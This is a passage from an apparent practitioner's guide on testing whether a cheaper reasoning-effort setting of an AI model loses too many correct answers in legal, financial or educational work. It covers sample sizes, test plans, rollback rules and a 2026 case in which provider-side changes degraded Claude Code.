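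A law office that asks 40 questions a week could lose two correct answers a week, or about 100 a year. If a memo relies on the answers to ten of these questions and the losses are independent, it has a 40% chance of being affected by at least one loss.

An operator can derive a more sensible target from the break-even rule:

highest acceptable loss rate = saving per question ÷ price of error

This limit is cautious because it ignores questions that only the cheaper setting answers correctly. In the earlier Fable 5.2 example, using low effort instead of max saved about $1.54 on a very hard question. If an error costs $30, a loss rate of up to about 5% is acceptable. If it costs $2,000, the limit is 0.077%, or one question in 1,300. For an exam board that saves 20 cents a script while each wrong grade costs a student $2,000, the limit is one script in 10,000.

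### How many cases a test needs

If the true loss rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no losses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To rule out a loss rate of *r* or more with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough cases without a loss to bring this chance down to 5%. For a 5% loss rate, 59 such cases are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

| Loss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no losses | Cases needed with one loss |
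|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The number of cases needed, if none shows a loss, is roughly three divided by the loss rate. The operator must fix the number in advance. It can't start with 59 cases, see one loss and then add 34 more as if it had planned to test 93.

Even when the target is 5%, the minimum of 59 cases is often a poor choice. A setting that loses only 1% of questions has a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without a loss. With 200 cases, the test allows up to four losses, and the same setting has a 95% chance of passing. The main drawback of too small a test is that the operator may reject a setting that could safely have saved compute.

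The cases also have to be independent. If a firm tests 300 questions about the same standard contract, one misread clause could affect all of them, so they count as far fewer than 300. Running 59 cases five times shows how consistent the model is on those cases, but they still count as 59, not 295.

Strict targets can make testing cost more than it saves. Ruling out a 0.077% loss rate takes about 3,890 cases. Running each case at both low and max effort costs $2.02, or about $7,900 in total. If a lawyer at $349 an hour spends ten minutes marking each case, that adds about $226,000. A firm would have to answer roughly 150,000 questions at the cheaper setting to recover these costs.

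A law firm can cut the cost of marking by having lawyers mark only the cases where the two settings disagree, since switching to the cheaper setting can't lose a correct answer when both give the same one. If they disagree on 10% of cases, the firm recovers the cost of the test after about 20,000 questions. But someone still has to decide whether two differently worded answers give the same advice, and the firm learns nothing about errors that both settings make. A small firm will often do better to keep the higher setting and skip the test.

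### Rare errors, small groups and disputed answers

If the cheaper setting causes a disastrous error once in 1,000 cases, a test with 300 cases has a 74% chance of containing no such error. The operator can add a separate set of dangerous cases, such as letters with court deadlines or applications with conflicting income figures. It should report those results separately, because a set with unusually many dangerous cases doesn't show how often errors occur in ordinary work.

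A good overall result can also hide a bad one for a small group. Suppose 5% of a lender's applicants earn income abroad, and the cheaper setting loses 20% of their files but no others, so the overall loss is only 1%. In a random sample of 299 files, about 15 would come from this group, and even if all 15 were handled correctly, the lender couldn't rule out a loss rate of 18% for the group. Getting 59 files from the group would take a random sample of about 1,180, so it makes more sense to select them deliberately.

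The more groups the lender tests, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by luck. If it tests ten groups and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them, it can allow a 0.5% chance for each. Each group then needs 104 files without a loss instead of 59.

Some cases have no agreed answer. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, note that confidentiality and legal liability restrict data in high-stakes fields, that expert labelling is expensive, and that institutions label cases inconsistently. If three experts each mark 10% of cases wrongly and independently, their majority verdict is still wrong on 2.8%. An operator can't confirm a 1% loss rate with labels that are wrong this often. The operator can set disputed cases aside for discussion, then calculate the loss rate twice, once counting the unresolved cases as losses and once not. If the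 setting passes only when they aren't counted as losses, the evidence isn't good enough.

### A test plan

Nobody has published a standard test for lowering reasoning effort in law, finance or education, but the evidence supports a plan like this:

1. Write down the largest acceptable loss, the number of cases, the important groups and the cost of each kind of error. Do this before running anything, and have someone who doesn't benefit from the saving approve it.
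2. Collect recent cases in the proportions in which they normally arrive, and add a separate set of dangerous ones. Leave out any cases that helped to write the prompts.
3. Run both settings on every case with the same model version, instructions and source documents.
4. Run each setting at least three times, and count the cases that change between identical runs.
5. Have experts mark the answers without knowing which setting produced them. They should also check the reasons and sources.
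6. Weight each error by the harm it would do, including harm to people outside the organisation.
7. Run a shadow trial on live work. The higher setting still supplies every answer, while the cheaper one runs in the background.
8. Start with a small share of low-risk cases, keep auditing, and switch back if the results cross a limit set in advance.

To see how the numbers fit together, suppose a firm runs both settings on 1,000 cases:

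| | Lower setting right | Lower setting wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Higher setting right | 900 | 30 |
| Higher setting wrong | 20 | 50 |

At the lower setting, accuracy falls from 93% to 92%, and 3% of the firm's previously correct answers become wrong. The uncertainty range for the change in accuracy runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4. If the firm decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most two points, the setting fails because the range extends past that margin. With 4,000 cases and the same proportions, the range would be a loss of 0.3 to 1.7 points, and the setting would pass. If the firm chose its margin after seeing the first result, it could pick 2.5 points and the setting would pass without any more evidence.

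The repeated runs show how much of the loss is luck. If a second run of the higher setting also loses 25 of the answers that its first run got right, the lower setting may be responsible for few of the 30. (Early-exit tests avoid this problem by taking both answers from the same piece of reasoning.)

The severity of the errors can still determine whether the cheaper setting is worth using. Suppose 27 of the lost answers would cost $50 each and three would cost $5,000 each, while the 20 gained answers are worth $50 each. The net harm is $15,350, compared with a compute saving of $1,540. Three severe errors are too few to estimate their rate precisely, but even one would cost more than the compute saving.

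A shadow trial costs slightly more than using the higher setting alone, at $2.02 a question instead of $1.78 in the Fable example, but nobody receives a worse answer while it runs. It can reveal problems that stored test cases miss, such as badly scanned documents or slow answers at busy times.

Dong and colleagues recommend checking for losses after the cheaper setting goes live by regularly running both settings on a sample with known answers. Suppose a lender audits 100 files a week, normally loses 2%, and switches back whenever it finds six or more losses. At the normal loss rate, it would make a needless switch less than once a year on average. If the rate jumped to 10%, it would have a 94% chance of noticing in the first week. If the rate only doubled to 4%, the chance would be about 21% a week, so the lender should also watch the total over several weeks.

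A rollback rule should also cover decisions made before the switch back. The lender needs to know which files the cheaper setting has handled since it last passed an audit, so that the lender can rerun them and contact anyone wrongly refused. One severe error, such as a law firm missing a court deadline, should be enough reason to switch back immediately.

### When the provider changes the setting

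A test result applies to the system that was tested. *PAC Reasoning* advises that operators may have to recalibrate when the models, the uncertainty score, the measure of loss or the mix of cases changes. A provider can change some of these without asking its customers.

This happened to users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces weeks of complaints to three changes:

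| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the product less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | One later test showed a 3% drop |

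Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, but the company now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". Most users stayed on medium even though the company explained the change in the product and later made the effort control easier to see. A message telling staff that they can choose a higher setting is therefore a weak safeguard.

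Fortune (2026) reported in April that Pro plan customers could not change the default setting in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, its agent for office work.

Anthropic's staff use of the product and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction to write shorter messages passed several weeks of internal tests before a broader set revealed a drop in performance. A typical customer would struggle to do better. If two versions disagree on 10% of cases, a customer needs roughly 870 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall in accuracy. Anthropic has since promised broader tests, gradual releases and a waiting period for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

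The model's weights stayed the same throughout, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A firm that recorded only the model's name would have seen no change in its records between February and March. The API was unaffected, so companies that built their own products on it kept the behaviour they had tested.

An operator can protect itself by using the API and specifying an exact model version and effort level in every request. It should record both with each answer, along with the version of its own instructions. These steps don't help when the provider retires the old version, or when staff use a chat or desktop app whose settings the operator can't lock. In either case, the operator should return to the higher setting, if it can, until the cheaper one passes the test again.
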